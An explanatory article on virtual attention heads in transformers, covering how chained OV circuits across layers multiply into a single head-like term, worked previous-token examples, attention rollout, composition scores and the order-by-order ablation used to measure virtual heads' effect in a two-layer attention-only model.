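# Virtual attention heads formed by chaining OV circuits across layers

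## How a chain of two attention heads acts as one head

A virtual attention head is a chain of two or more attention heads, in different layers of a transformer, that together have the mathematical form of a single head. The first head copies information from one token to another, and a head in a later layer copies it to a third. Multiplying the two operations together gives one term with its own attention pattern and its own transformation of the information it moves, although the model stores no separate weights for it. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small language models. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), a more recent design for efficient attention, uses "virtual head"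 in an unrelated sense.

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer adds its output to and every later layer reads from. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

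A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Only attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of each kind, 12 heads in every attention layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, according to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and studied attention-only models, which predict text badly but have a structure that one can write down in full.

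### The head as two separate operations

The heads in an attention layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. To determine where information comes from, a head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each possible source, and takes the dot product of the query with every key. A softmax function turns these scores into shares that sum to one. The shares for all positions form a matrix called the attention pattern A, in which row i shows how position i's attention is divided among the positions. GPT-style models are causal, so a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, and every entry of A above the diagonal is zero.

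The rest of the work concerns what the head moves. A value matrix, W_V, compresses the source vector into a small space (64 dimensions in GPT-2 small), and an output matrix, W_O, expands the result back to the full width of the residual stream. Since nothing nonlinear happens between the two, they multiply into a single OV matrix, W_OV = W_O·W_V. Let x be the residual stream written as a matrix with one row per position. The head's output is then

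h(x) = A · x · W_OVᵀ

The attention pattern A multiplies from the left and mixes positions. The OV matrix (transposed, because the vectors are rows) multiplies from the right and transforms each vector the same way at every position. The two multiplications give the same result in either order.

Elhage and colleagues write the pair as A ⊗ W_OV. The tensor sign ⊗ is bookkeeping: the matrix on its left acts across positions, the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position. One rule does nearly all the work in what follows:

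(A2 ⊗ W_OV2) · (A1 ⊗ W_OV1) = (A2·A1) ⊗ (W_OV2·W_OV1)

Applying one attention head after another multiplies their attention patterns together and their OV matrices together. Becker-Kahn (2024) remarks in *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* that the product of two heads therefore behaves much like a single true head, as long as the patterns stay fixed.

An attention head is not linear in its input, because its attention pattern A depends on that input through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model, recording every attention pattern in the first and reusing those patterns in the second instead of computing new ones. With the patterns frozen, each head is a linear map, and an attention-only model becomes a linear function from tokens to logits.

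### Multiplying out a two-layer model

A layer of frozen heads is a sum. It consists of the identity, Id, which stands for the residual stream passing through unchanged, plus one term for each head. A two-layer attention-only model is therefore a product of four factors, which act from right to left:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ A2 ⊗ W_OV2) · (Id + Σ A1 ⊗ W_OV1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The first sum runs over the heads of the second layer, the other over the heads of the first. Now expand the brackets, just as (1 + b)(1 + a) expands into 1 + a + b + ba:

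T = Id ⊗ (W_U·W_E)

+ Σ A1 ⊗ (W_U·W_OV1·W_E) + Σ A2 ⊗ (W_U·W_OV2·W_E)

+ ΣΣ (A2·A1) ⊗ (W_U·W_OV2·W_OV1·W_E)

Every term is now a path from input to output that, at each layer, either passes through one head or skips the layer. The order of a path is the number of heads on it. The top line is the direct path, which has order 0. It moves no information between positions, so it can only help predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The middle line contains the single heads, which have order 1. The bottom line contains the virtual attention heads, which have order 2, with one for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads.

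*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives the same result without tensor notation. It starts with a second-layer head whose input is the embedded text X plus everything the first layer added. The head's output is the sum of a part that comes directly from X and, for each first-layer head, a part equal to W_OV2·W_OV1·X·A1ᵀ·A2ᵀ. The attention patterns appear transposed and on the right because the paper stores tokens as columns, while the formulas above store them as rows.

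The decomposition was not new in December 2021. Earlier that year, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had proved it for attention networks of any depth. They treat a skipped layer as a pass through an extra "head 0", whose pattern and OV matrix are both the identity, and write the output as a sum over all sequences of heads. Their aim was to show that attention without skip connections or MLP layers quickly drives the vectors at all positions towards the same vector. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and colleagues had derived the same structure, and present their own contribution as using this kind of mathematics to reverse-engineer trained models.

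### Why the product has the form of a head

For A2·A1 to count as an attention pattern, its entries must not be negative, each row must sum to one, and no position may attend to a later one. All of this follows from how matrices multiply. The entry in row i and column k is

(A2·A1)ik = Σj A2ij · A1jk

where j runs over the possible stopping places. Take a second head that, at position 5, gives 0.7 of its attention to position 4 and 0.3 to position 2. Suppose that the first head had divided its attention at position 4 equally between positions 1 and 3, and at position 2 had attended wholly to position 1. The virtual head then gives position 1 a share of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and position 3 a share of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The shares sum to one. They always will, because each stopping place hands on exactly the share it received, and Dong and colleagues rest their proof on this fact about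 row-stochastic matrices (matrices of non-negative entries whose rows sum to one). Causality survives too: if k is no later than j, and j no later than i, then k is no later than i.

In the example, position 5 receives information from positions 1 and 3 even though the second head attends to neither, which is why virtual heads are interesting. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a head that attends to the subject of a sentence could combine with another head to attend to the subject of the previous clause, a pattern that would be awkward for one head to compute.

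The first head's OV matrix maps a vector v at the source to W_OV1·v at the intermediate position, and the second head's maps that to W_OV2·W_OV1·v at the destination. The product W_OV2·W_OV1 is therefore the virtual head's OV matrix. Longer chains work the same way. A third head in a later layer multiplies in another attention pattern and another OV matrix, giving a virtual head of order 3.

### Where the likeness stops

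An ordinary head computes its pattern from a single query-key form. The score between a receiver and a source depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and the rest of the text affects the pattern only through the softmax normalisation. A virtual head has no such form. Its pattern is a product of the outputs of two softmaxes, and the share that passes from position 1 to position 5 also depends on the tokens at positions 2 and 4. For example, changing the token at position 4 may change where the first head attends from there, which alters the virtual pattern even if the vectors at positions 1 and 5 stay the same.

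A virtual head is also hard to remove. Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablation, which means setting its output to zero or replacing it, then measuring how much worse the model does. Unlike an ordinary head, a virtual head has no separate output to set to zero. It exists only as a term in the expanded equation, and zeroing either of the heads that form it removes other terms too. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, ablating one first-layer head removes that head's own term and all 12 virtual heads that begin with it. It can also change where the second-layer heads attend. To isolate terms of a given order, Elhage and colleagues had to devise a procedure that runs the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, and even that procedure removes all the virtual heads of an order together.

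Then there is the question of size. Written out in full, the OV matrix of a two-head chain is

W_OV2·W_OV1 = W_O2 · (W_V2·W_O1) · W_V1

Everything that passes along the chain goes through the small matrix in the middle, which is 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The rank of the product, the number of independent directions it can carry, is therefore at most the head dimension, as it is for a single head. The effective rank may be far lower, because the middle matrix measures how far the directions that the second head reads overlap with the directions that the first head writes. Each head uses only 64 of 768 dimensions, so the overlap can easily be small, and if there is none, the product is zero. The term for the chain is therefore always present in the algebra, but it may have little or no effect.

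The overlap can be estimated from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm of the product matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the product of the two OV matrices' norms. Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions can dominate this score, and propose a measure based only on the angles between the two subspaces. In GPT-2 small, their measure links heads that earlier research had already connected through queries and keys. Among the 20 highest-scoring pairs connected through values, however, only one joined two heads to which they could attach a known role. This may mean that important virtual heads have gone unnoticed, or that overlap in the weights is a poor predictor of which heads the model uses together. The score does not account for attention patterns, and two heads with high overlap contribute nothing as a virtual head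 if the second never attends to a position where the first has written relevant information.

### Value, query and key composition

Virtual heads arise from value composition, one of three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. Here, the later head computes its values from the earlier head's output and moves that information onward. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and therefore which keys the receiving position matches. In key composition, it changes the later head's keys, and therefore which source positions match the query.

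Only value composition yields a virtual head. When one head moves information and a second head moves it again, the combined effect is still a movement of information, so it reduces to the form of a single head, A ⊗ W_OV. When the earlier head acts on the later head's queries or keys instead, its output feeds a softmax, and its effect appears inside the later head's attention pattern, A2. Induction heads, which form the best-known circuit in small transformers, depend on key composition. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. It can find the right position because an earlier head has marked each position with the identity of the token before it. The product of the two heads' OV matrices plays no part in this explanation.

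Freezing the patterns can hide this second kind of influence, because the frozen A2 already includes the first head's effect on the second head's queries and keys. One head can therefore have a large effect on another even when the virtual-head term is small.

### What the algebra assumes

When an idealised attention-only model is expanded using the attention patterns it produced on a given prompt, the terms add up exactly to its logits for that prompt. Freezing the patterns becomes a substantive assumption when an experimenter changes something, such as the first head's output, but keeps the second head's pattern, A2, at its old value, because the model would otherwise have recomputed it. A virtual head's pattern also depends on the prompt, but its OV matrix is the same for every prompt because it consists only of weights.

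Real transformers also apply layer normalisation whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. Nanda's glossary lists four steps: subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by learned weights and add a learned bias. All but the division can be folded into neighbouring matrices and biases. The division depends on the input, but the derivation treats it as a fixed scaling, recorded and held constant like the attention patterns. Each position has its own scaling factor, so the rows of the combined pattern no longer sum exactly to one when these factors are included. Elhage and colleagues point out that paths through different sets of layers are also scaled differently, which makes it hard to compare the importance of virtual heads built from different layers.

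Biases are less of a problem, and the derivation can leave them out. The rows of every attention pattern sum to one, so a vector added equally at all positions stays constant across positions however the heads mix it. Dong and colleagues show that in their attention-only networks, all the biases combine into one term that is the same at every position.

The most serious omission here is the MLP layers, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A virtual head still exists when an MLP layer sits between its two heads, because the residual stream carries the first head's output past the layer unchanged and the second head can read it. But the MLP layer also reads that output, transforms it nonlinearly and adds the result to the stream. Information that reaches the second head through the MLP layer also moves in two steps, but not through a virtual head in the strict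 sense.

Value composition is easy to confuse with a virtual attention head, as an example from Nanda's glossary shows. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model may move the fact "is located in Paris" from the "Tower" position to the position of "in". Nanda calls this value composition, using the term whenever a head's values read the output of any earlier component. But before that head can move the fact, an earlier head has to bring "Eiffel" to the "Tower" position, and a component between the two heads, probably an MLP layer, has to look up the location. Information about "Eiffel" therefore reaches the last word through two heads, but the matrix W_OV2·W_OV1 does not describe how it was transformed, because the matrix leaves out the lookup.

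*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) separates a content pathway, which runs through the values, from a control pathway of attention scores, and extends this split to the gates inside modern MLP layers. Freezing the gates too makes a path through an MLP layer linear for one prompt, but the matrix along that path changes with the prompt, unlike a virtual head's OV matrix.

### Where a virtual head's output ends up

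In the expansion above, the unembedding matrix turns the virtual head's output directly into logits, raising those of some next tokens and lowering those of others. A two-layer attention-only model has no later layer to read this output, so it can affect only the logits. In the one such model that Elhage and colleagues tested, virtual heads lowered the prediction error only a little.

Deeper models offer other destinations. The output can enter the query or key of a head in a third or later layer and so help to determine where that head attends. An analysis that freezes all patterns and reads off the logits will miss this effect, because it holds fixed the very thing that the virtual head changes. (If the output enters a later head's value input instead, the chain has just grown by one head.)

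The last destination is an MLP layer. The path is linear until the layer applies its nonlinear function, so the product W_I·W_OV2·W_OV1·W_E, where W_I is the layer's input matrix, gives what each source token contributes to each neuron's input through the virtual head. After the nonlinearity, the neuron's output also depends on everything else it receives, so no fixed matrix connects the source token to the logits.

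## Two previous-token heads that together look two tokens back

The easiest virtual head to work out by hand joins two previous-token heads in successive layers. Let each of them give 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the current one. (The figures are invented, but previous-token heads are common in trained models.) Position 1 has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. On a sequence of four tokens, both heads then have this attention pattern, A:

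| Receiving position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The virtual head's pattern is A·A:

| Receiving position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

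In the last row, position 4 reaches token 2 only when both heads attend one position back, which gives a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It reaches token 3 when either head attends one position back and the other attends to the current position, which gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The remaining 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 stays on token 4, because both heads attend to the current position.

The start of the sequence distorts the pattern. Position 2 has no token two positions back, so the share that would have gone there is added to token 1, which gets 0.96. Position 3 is the first with the full pattern.

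With a third head of the same kind in a later layer, the token three back gets 0.512 of the attention, the token two back 0.384, the previous token 0.096 and the current token 0.008. Each added head extends the reach by one token but also spreads the attention over more tokens. With ten such heads, the token ten back would get only about 0.11.

### The same pattern with different OV matrices

The share of 0.64 measures where the virtual head looks, but not what it brings back. To show what it brings back, we can use a residual stream only four numbers wide, in which the token embeddings use the first two numbers and leave the other two at zero. The matrix diag(1,1,0,0) keeps the first two numbers of a vector and sets the rest to zero.

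If both heads have diag(1,1,0,0) as their OV matrix, the product is also diag(1,1,0,0), so the virtual head copies. If x2, x3 and x4 are the embeddings of the last three tokens, all the paths sum to 0.64·x2 + 1.92·x3 + 1.44·x4 at position 4. This sum includes the token two back, but adds it to the other two in the same two dimensions, so a later layer cannot easily separate the tokens by position.

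If the second head's OV matrix is diag(0,0,1,1) instead, it copies just as well, but it reads the two dimensions that the first head never writes to. The product of the two OV matrices is then zero, so the virtual head's output is zero. The product of the attention patterns is still 0.64, but even a pattern product of 1 would give zero output.

In a third arrangement, the first head moves the contents of dimensions 1 and 2 into dimensions 3 and 4, and the second head moves them back. The product of their OV matrices is diag(1,1,0,0), which copies dimensions 1 and 2 perfectly, although neither head copies in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues detect copying heads by looking for positive eigenvalues, which occur when a matrix maps some direction to a positive multiple of itself. Here every eigenvalue of both matrices is zero, so the test would miss the pair. This arrangement also gives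 a cleaner two-back signal than the first one, because the second head reads only what the first head wrote. Its entire output is therefore the virtual head's output, 0.64·x2 + 0.32·x3 + 0.04·x4.

### What attention rollout leaves out

Attention rollout traces a model's output back to its input tokens using only the attention patterns. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one pattern, average that pattern with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. For the constructed pair, with one head per layer, the rollout is (0.5·A + 0.5·Id)². For position 4, it assigns 0.36 to the token itself, 0.48 to the previous token and 0.16 to the token two back.

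When both heads copy within the same subspace, these shares are exactly right, because 1.44, 1.92 and 0.64 are in the same proportions. With the orthogonal OV matrices, the token two back contributes nothing, but rollout still assigns it a share of 0.16. Rollout cannot distinguish the two models because their attention patterns are identical.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with that effect was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, so multiplying the patterns clearly recovered something real. For a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews,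 they compared both measures with input gradients instead, and rollout barely raised the correlation, from 0.09 to 0.13. They warn that the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

They also expect problems in causal models, where the mask pushes rollout towards the earliest tokens. The 0.96 in the second row of the product above is a small example of this. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollouts for six language models, three of them causal. Most of the weight lands on a few unimportant tokens, and the rollouts for different sentences look much alike. The other three models have no causal mask, so the mask cannot fully explain this pattern.

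One fix is to account for the size of what each head moves. *GlobEnc* (2022) does this by applying rollout to scores built from vector norms, residual connections and layer normalisation instead of raw attention weights. This helps when a head attends strongly to a token but moves almost nothing from it. It does not obviously help with the orthogonal pair, because the problem there is the direction of the vectors and a norm measures only length.

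Researchers still use rollout, but make narrower claims for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, and explicitly not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) analyses a two-layer transformer applied to the game Pac-Man. The product term A2·A1 had a much smaller norm than either single-layer term, and the rollout scores barely changed without it. Each row of a product of attention patterns still sums to one, so the small norm may only mean that the attention is spread over many tokens, not that the virtual heads were weak. The calculation also does not involve the OV matrices.

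### How much overlap to expect by chance

Real heads fall somewhere between the shared and the orthogonal case. Written as a formula, the overlap score of Elhage and colleagues, or the normalised size of the product, is

C = ‖W_OV2·W_OV1‖ / (‖W_OV2‖·‖W_OV1‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. In the four-dimensional example it is 0.71 for the two identical matrices and 0 for the orthogonal ones. A trained model's scores are far lower, and to read them one has to know what two unrelated heads would get.

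Wang (2026) shows in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that if either head's directions are rotated at random, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d_model, where d_model is the width of the residual stream, regardless of the individual directions' strengths. The typical chance score is therefore about 1/√d_model, or 0.036 when d_model is 768.

The score for a perfect match can be calculated from the definition, though this is not a published measurement. Suppose two heads of dimension 64 have perfectly matching subspaces, and each treats all 64 directions with equal strength (a "flat spectrum"). Each OV matrix then has norm √64 = 8, and so does their product, which gives C = 8/(8 × 8) = 0.125. This is only about three and a half times the score of a random match, so even a score as small as 0.1 is close to the maximum for such heads.

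Scores can exceed 0.125 when the spectra are not flat. Wang shows that C² is an average of the squared cosines between the directions the first head writes and the directions the second head reads, weighted by the strength of each. If nearly all of both heads' strength lies in one shared direction, C approaches 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues object to this dominance of a few strong directions.

Random heads are also not orthogonal. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace. Two unrelated heads therefore overlap slightly, and a score close to zero needs explaining as much as a high one.

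Wang finds many such pairs. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang compared C² with its distribution under random rotation and counted the pairs more than two standard deviations above or below chance. For value composition in GPT-2 small, 25% of pairs are above chance and 65% are below. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, 31% are above and 50% are below. For query and key composition, more pairs are above chance than below in all seven models Wang mapped. At initialisation, nearly every pair is at chance. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, pairs above chance appeared within the first thousand steps, and pairs below chance appeared later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

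So training seems to push most pairs of heads towards the orthogonal case, at least for their values. Wang leaves open why. A head that reads the original token embeddings may do better when earlier heads' output doesn't interfere, but nobody has shown this. The quarter of pairs above chance are the natural candidates for virtual heads that matter, though weights show only what a pair could pass on.

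Composing a head with itself squares its OV matrix T. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, looked for heads where this square is nearly a multiple of the original matrix, T² ≈ αT. This is a scaled version of idempotence, in which applying a matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once, as with diag(1,1,0,0). They scored all 15,936 heads of six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters by the squared cosine between T² and T, treating each matrix as one long vector. Depending on the model, 4% to 8% of heads scored at least 0.9. When they paired a head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer, no pair came near that level. The property therefore depends on how training has fitted a head's two matrices to each other.

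In the three largest models, α is negative for 69–76% of these heads. Such a head writes roughly the negative of what it reads, so chaining two of them restores the original sign.

This does not show that trained heads are built for chaining, because a head never reads its own output within a single pass through the model. Feng and Li also found that the relation extends to heads that share a value matrix, but those heads run in parallel in the same layer, so they cannot form a virtual head either. Feng and Li say they have not established that the model composes these operators when it runs. A good chain also doesn't need the property, since each matrix has a square of zero in the arrangement above that moves information out and back.

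### Do virtual heads replace heads that look two back?

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token, but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that models may not need heads that attend two tokens back, because virtual heads already provide whatever is useful from that position. This is possible because two ordinary previous-token heads together give the token two back a share of 0.64 without extra weights, provided that the second head's OV matrix reads the information that the first head's OV matrix writes.

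Older evidence also suggests that such heads are uncommon. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) labels a head in a translation model "positional" if its strongest attention falls on one fixed relative position at least 90% of the time. For every head that met this threshold, that position was the token just before or just after.

But Elhage and colleagues also describe single heads that look back more than one token. The previous-token head in their two-layer model gives some attention to the token two back. Other two-layer models of theirs develop a head that attends "a bit further" than the previous token. Their corrected composition diagram shows two induction heads drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

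A two-layer attention-only model included with the software library TransformerLens has a clearer case. According to the blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, one of its first-layer heads attends mostly two tokens back. With only position embeddings as input, the head puts about 0.59 of its attention on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back. The constructed chain's weights for the same positions are 0.64, 0.32 and 0, so this single head does nearly what two previous-token heads would do together. With real tokens, its attention is spread more evenly, and the head computes something like a weighted average over the last five tokens.

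A companion post, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, shows what the look-back-two head is for. Each prompt contained one passage in which token B followed the pair A X, and another in which D followed C X. The prompt then repeated A X, and the model could choose correctly between B and D only by using the token two back. It gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. Swapping one head's activations at a time between prompts with different answers showed that both the previous-token head and the look-back-two head mattered for these three-token sequences. For sequences of four and five tokens, the look-back-two head mattered most among the first-layer heads. The post's explanation is that an induction head in the second layer uses the information from these heads in its queries and keys to find the right earlier passage.

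This use matters for the speculation because a virtual head could not have done the same job. In a two-layer model, a virtual head's output comes too late to affect where any head attends, so a first-layer head has to fetch the token in one step. A deeper model could use two early layers instead. The look-back-two head is therefore a counterexample to the observation that such heads do not occur, but only weak evidence against the idea that virtual heads make them unnecessary in models with enough layers.

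Evidence from larger models further weakens that idea. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that concentrate on a fixed distance. All three models have such heads at distances below five, and Qwen has one in its second layer that looks two tokens back. The pattern persists when the input is random tokens, so it does not depend on what the text says. These models have enough layers to build chains, yet at least one of them has a two-back head anyway. However, a head needed to put an average of only 0.1 of its attention at the given distance to qualify, much less than the 0.64 of the constructed chain.

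Whether one head can look exactly two back also depends on how the model represents position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports on small models trained to pick out the token at a fixed distance. With ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, accuracy was about 0.97 for the previous token but only 0.11–0.13 for the token two back, where guessing would give 0.05. The model attended to the previous token instead. With rotary embeddings (RoPE), which encode relative position by rotating queries and keys, a head could select any distance tested. The three models of Cheng and colleagues use RoPE. In an ALiBi model, two-back heads might be rare simply because they are hard to build. That difficulty cannot explain what Elhage and colleagues saw, since they say the position embeddings in their models let a head select any offset.

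None of these studies tests the substitution. To test it, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, prevent later heads in one from reading earlier heads' output into their values, and see whether that model develops more two-back heads. For now, the speculation rests on a sound mechanism but little other evidence. Wang's finding that most pairs of heads avoid value composition counts mildly against it, but a model needs only one well-matched pair of previous-token heads to obtain the token two back.

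### Why a chain cannot step forward

In a causal model, each step back along a chain of heads leads to the same position or an earlier one. Chaining can therefore let a model reach further back, but it can't go back to a particular token and then move forward to a later one.

Induction requires exactly that step. In the sequence A B … A, the model should predict B. The second A can find the first A by matching tokens, but the useful token sits one place to the right. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, put this in terms of virtual heads. Let the first A be at position i, B at i+1 and the second A at j. The virtual head's attention to B is

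(A2·A1)j,i+1 = Σk A2jk · A1k,i+1, with k running from i+1 to j

The sum does not include position i. B comes after position i, so the first head cannot read B when it acts there. However strongly the second head attends to the first A, it gets no information from that position about the token that followed.

The chain can still reach B through a stop at B itself or at a later position, but the heads have to select that stop. Without query or key composition, the attention score between two positions depends only on those positions and the tokens there. The score therefore can't reflect that B came after an A, so the heads don't favor B over any other token in the text. Induction heads get this information through key composition, which value composition alone cannot replace.

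The obstacle is the causal mask, not the chaining. In an encoder without this mask, a first head could attend one token ahead and copy B back to the position of the first A. A second head could then match the two As and copy B from there. The positional heads in translation models that attend to the next token could perform the first step.

Xu and colleagues see the detour through keys as a drawback, because B's position has to store information about A even when that doesn't help predict what follows B. They instead let each head build its keys and values from a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens. A head can then match on the previous token's key and take the current token's value, so it doesn't need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In their tests on random sequences with repeats, a standard one-layer transformer struggled to learn induction, while the modified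 one-layer model learned it perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model.

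## Removing every virtual head at once from a two-layer language model

Two chained previous-token heads can attend two tokens back, but that doesn't show whether a trained model benefits from its chains. Elhage and colleagues measured the benefit in a two-layer attention-only language model. Their example models typically have 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, and a context of 2,048 tokens.

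Unusually, these models add position embeddings only where a head computes its queries and keys, never to the residual stream. A virtual head can therefore pass on a token's identity but not its position embedding. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so a chain of heads there could also carry positions.

At first, Elhage and colleagues ignored the virtual heads. They had computed their overlap score for each pair of heads in different layers, separately for queries, keys and values, and subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. The resulting diagram showed substantial composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. No pair stood out for its values. (They later found an error in this diagram.)

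*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tentatively attributes such sparse composition to the scarcity of second-layer heads in a small model. A head that doesn't compose can still learn skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together make some next token more likely, as "keep" and "in" do for "mind". Composition has to be more useful than the skip-trigrams it displaces, and only the key composition found in the model seems to have been.

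Virtual heads that are weak individually can still have a large combined effect. If each of the 144 virtual heads in a two-layer model of this size raised the logit of the correct next token by only 0.01 relative to the other tokens, together they would raise it by 1.44, which would multiply the odds of the correct token by about four. To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues had to remove all the virtual heads together.

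### Sorting the terms by order

Computing each term of the expanded equation separately would make it possible to leave out the virtual heads, but the cost grows exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues instead run the ordinary model several times on the same text and control what each head adds to the residual stream:

1. Run the model normally and record all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again, forcing every head to use its recorded pattern. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
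3. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output that the same head gave in the run before. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the runs include the longest paths in the model.

Suppose a model has one position, one head per layer and a residual stream that is a single number, starting at 1. The first-layer head multiplies its input by 2, and the second-layer head multiplies its input by 3. The full model gives (1 + 3) × (1 + 2) = 12, which expands to 1 + 2 + 3 + 6, where the 6 is the virtual head's term, 3 × 2.

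| Run with frozen patterns | Added for the two heads | Final stream | New outputs of the two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Run 1 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
| Run 2 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 2 and 9 |

In run 0, both heads read the starting value of 1, so their outputs of 2 and 3 are the single-head terms. Run 1 adds those outputs to the stream and ends at 6, the full result without the virtual head's contribution. During that run, the second-layer head reads 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs 9, which includes the virtual head's contribution of 6. Run 2 adds this 9 and the first-layer head's 2 to the starting value and reaches 12.

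### Why each run adds exactly one order

The same holds for any number of layers and heads. We need to prove that in run k, the residual stream at every layer is the sum of all paths of order k or less up to that layer.

In run 0, the stream contains only the token embeddings, which are the path of order 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for run k − 1. With frozen patterns, each head is linear, so when it reads a sum of paths, it outputs the sum of those paths, each extended by that head. The output of each head in run k − 1 is therefore the sum of all paths of order 1 to k that end in that head. Run k adds these outputs to the embeddings, which supply the path of order 0. Every path of order 1 to k has exactly one last head, so it enters the sum exactly once. The claim therefore holds for run k, and by induction for every run.

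The unembedding matrix is also linear, so the logits of run k contain exactly the terms of order k or lower. The drop in loss from run k − 1 to run k is the marginal effect of the order-k terms. In a two-layer model, run 0 has only the direct path, run 1 adds the single heads, and run 2 adds the virtual heads, which restores the full model. Run 2 is optional because the recording run already gives the same loss.

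The proof treats layer normalisation as a fixed scaling, but the published steps freeze only the attention patterns. If the normalisation is recomputed in each run, the early runs rescale a stream that is missing much of its content. The heads are then no longer exactly linear, and some of the effect of one order may be counted under another. The last run still matches the full model, because each run computes the stream correctly for one more layer than the run before. The total drop in loss is therefore still correct, although its division among the orders is approximate.

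### A small effect

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, which is a natural baseline for judging the direct path.

Elhage and colleagues give the losses only in a chart, but they report that the virtual heads have a "pretty small marginal effect" in this model. To understand two-layer attention-only models, they advise concentrating on the direct path and the single heads rather than the virtual heads.

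They also split the single-head terms by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads deserve the most attention. In these terms, a second-layer head applies its OV matrix to the token embeddings, just as a first-layer head does. Its only structural advantage is that its attention pattern can depend on what the first layer wrote. The difference between the layers therefore probably reflects composition through queries or keys, which the procedure counts as part of the second-layer head's effect.

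### Induction heads count as single heads

In this model, key composition produces induction heads. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already occurred once when the model reads another "D". The previous-token head has copied the first "D" to the position of the earlier "urs", and the induction head's query at the new "D" matches that copy. The induction head then attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the logit for "urs" as the next token.

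Written out, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j includes the term

x_iᵀ · W_QK · W_OV1 · x_(j−1)

where x_i and x_(j−1) are the embeddings of the current token and of the token just before position j, W_OV1 is the previous-token head's OV matrix, and W_QK combines the induction head's query and key matrices. For simplicity, this assumes that the previous-token head puts all its attention one token back. If W_QK·W_OV1 gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token is the same as the current one. If there is no such position, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.
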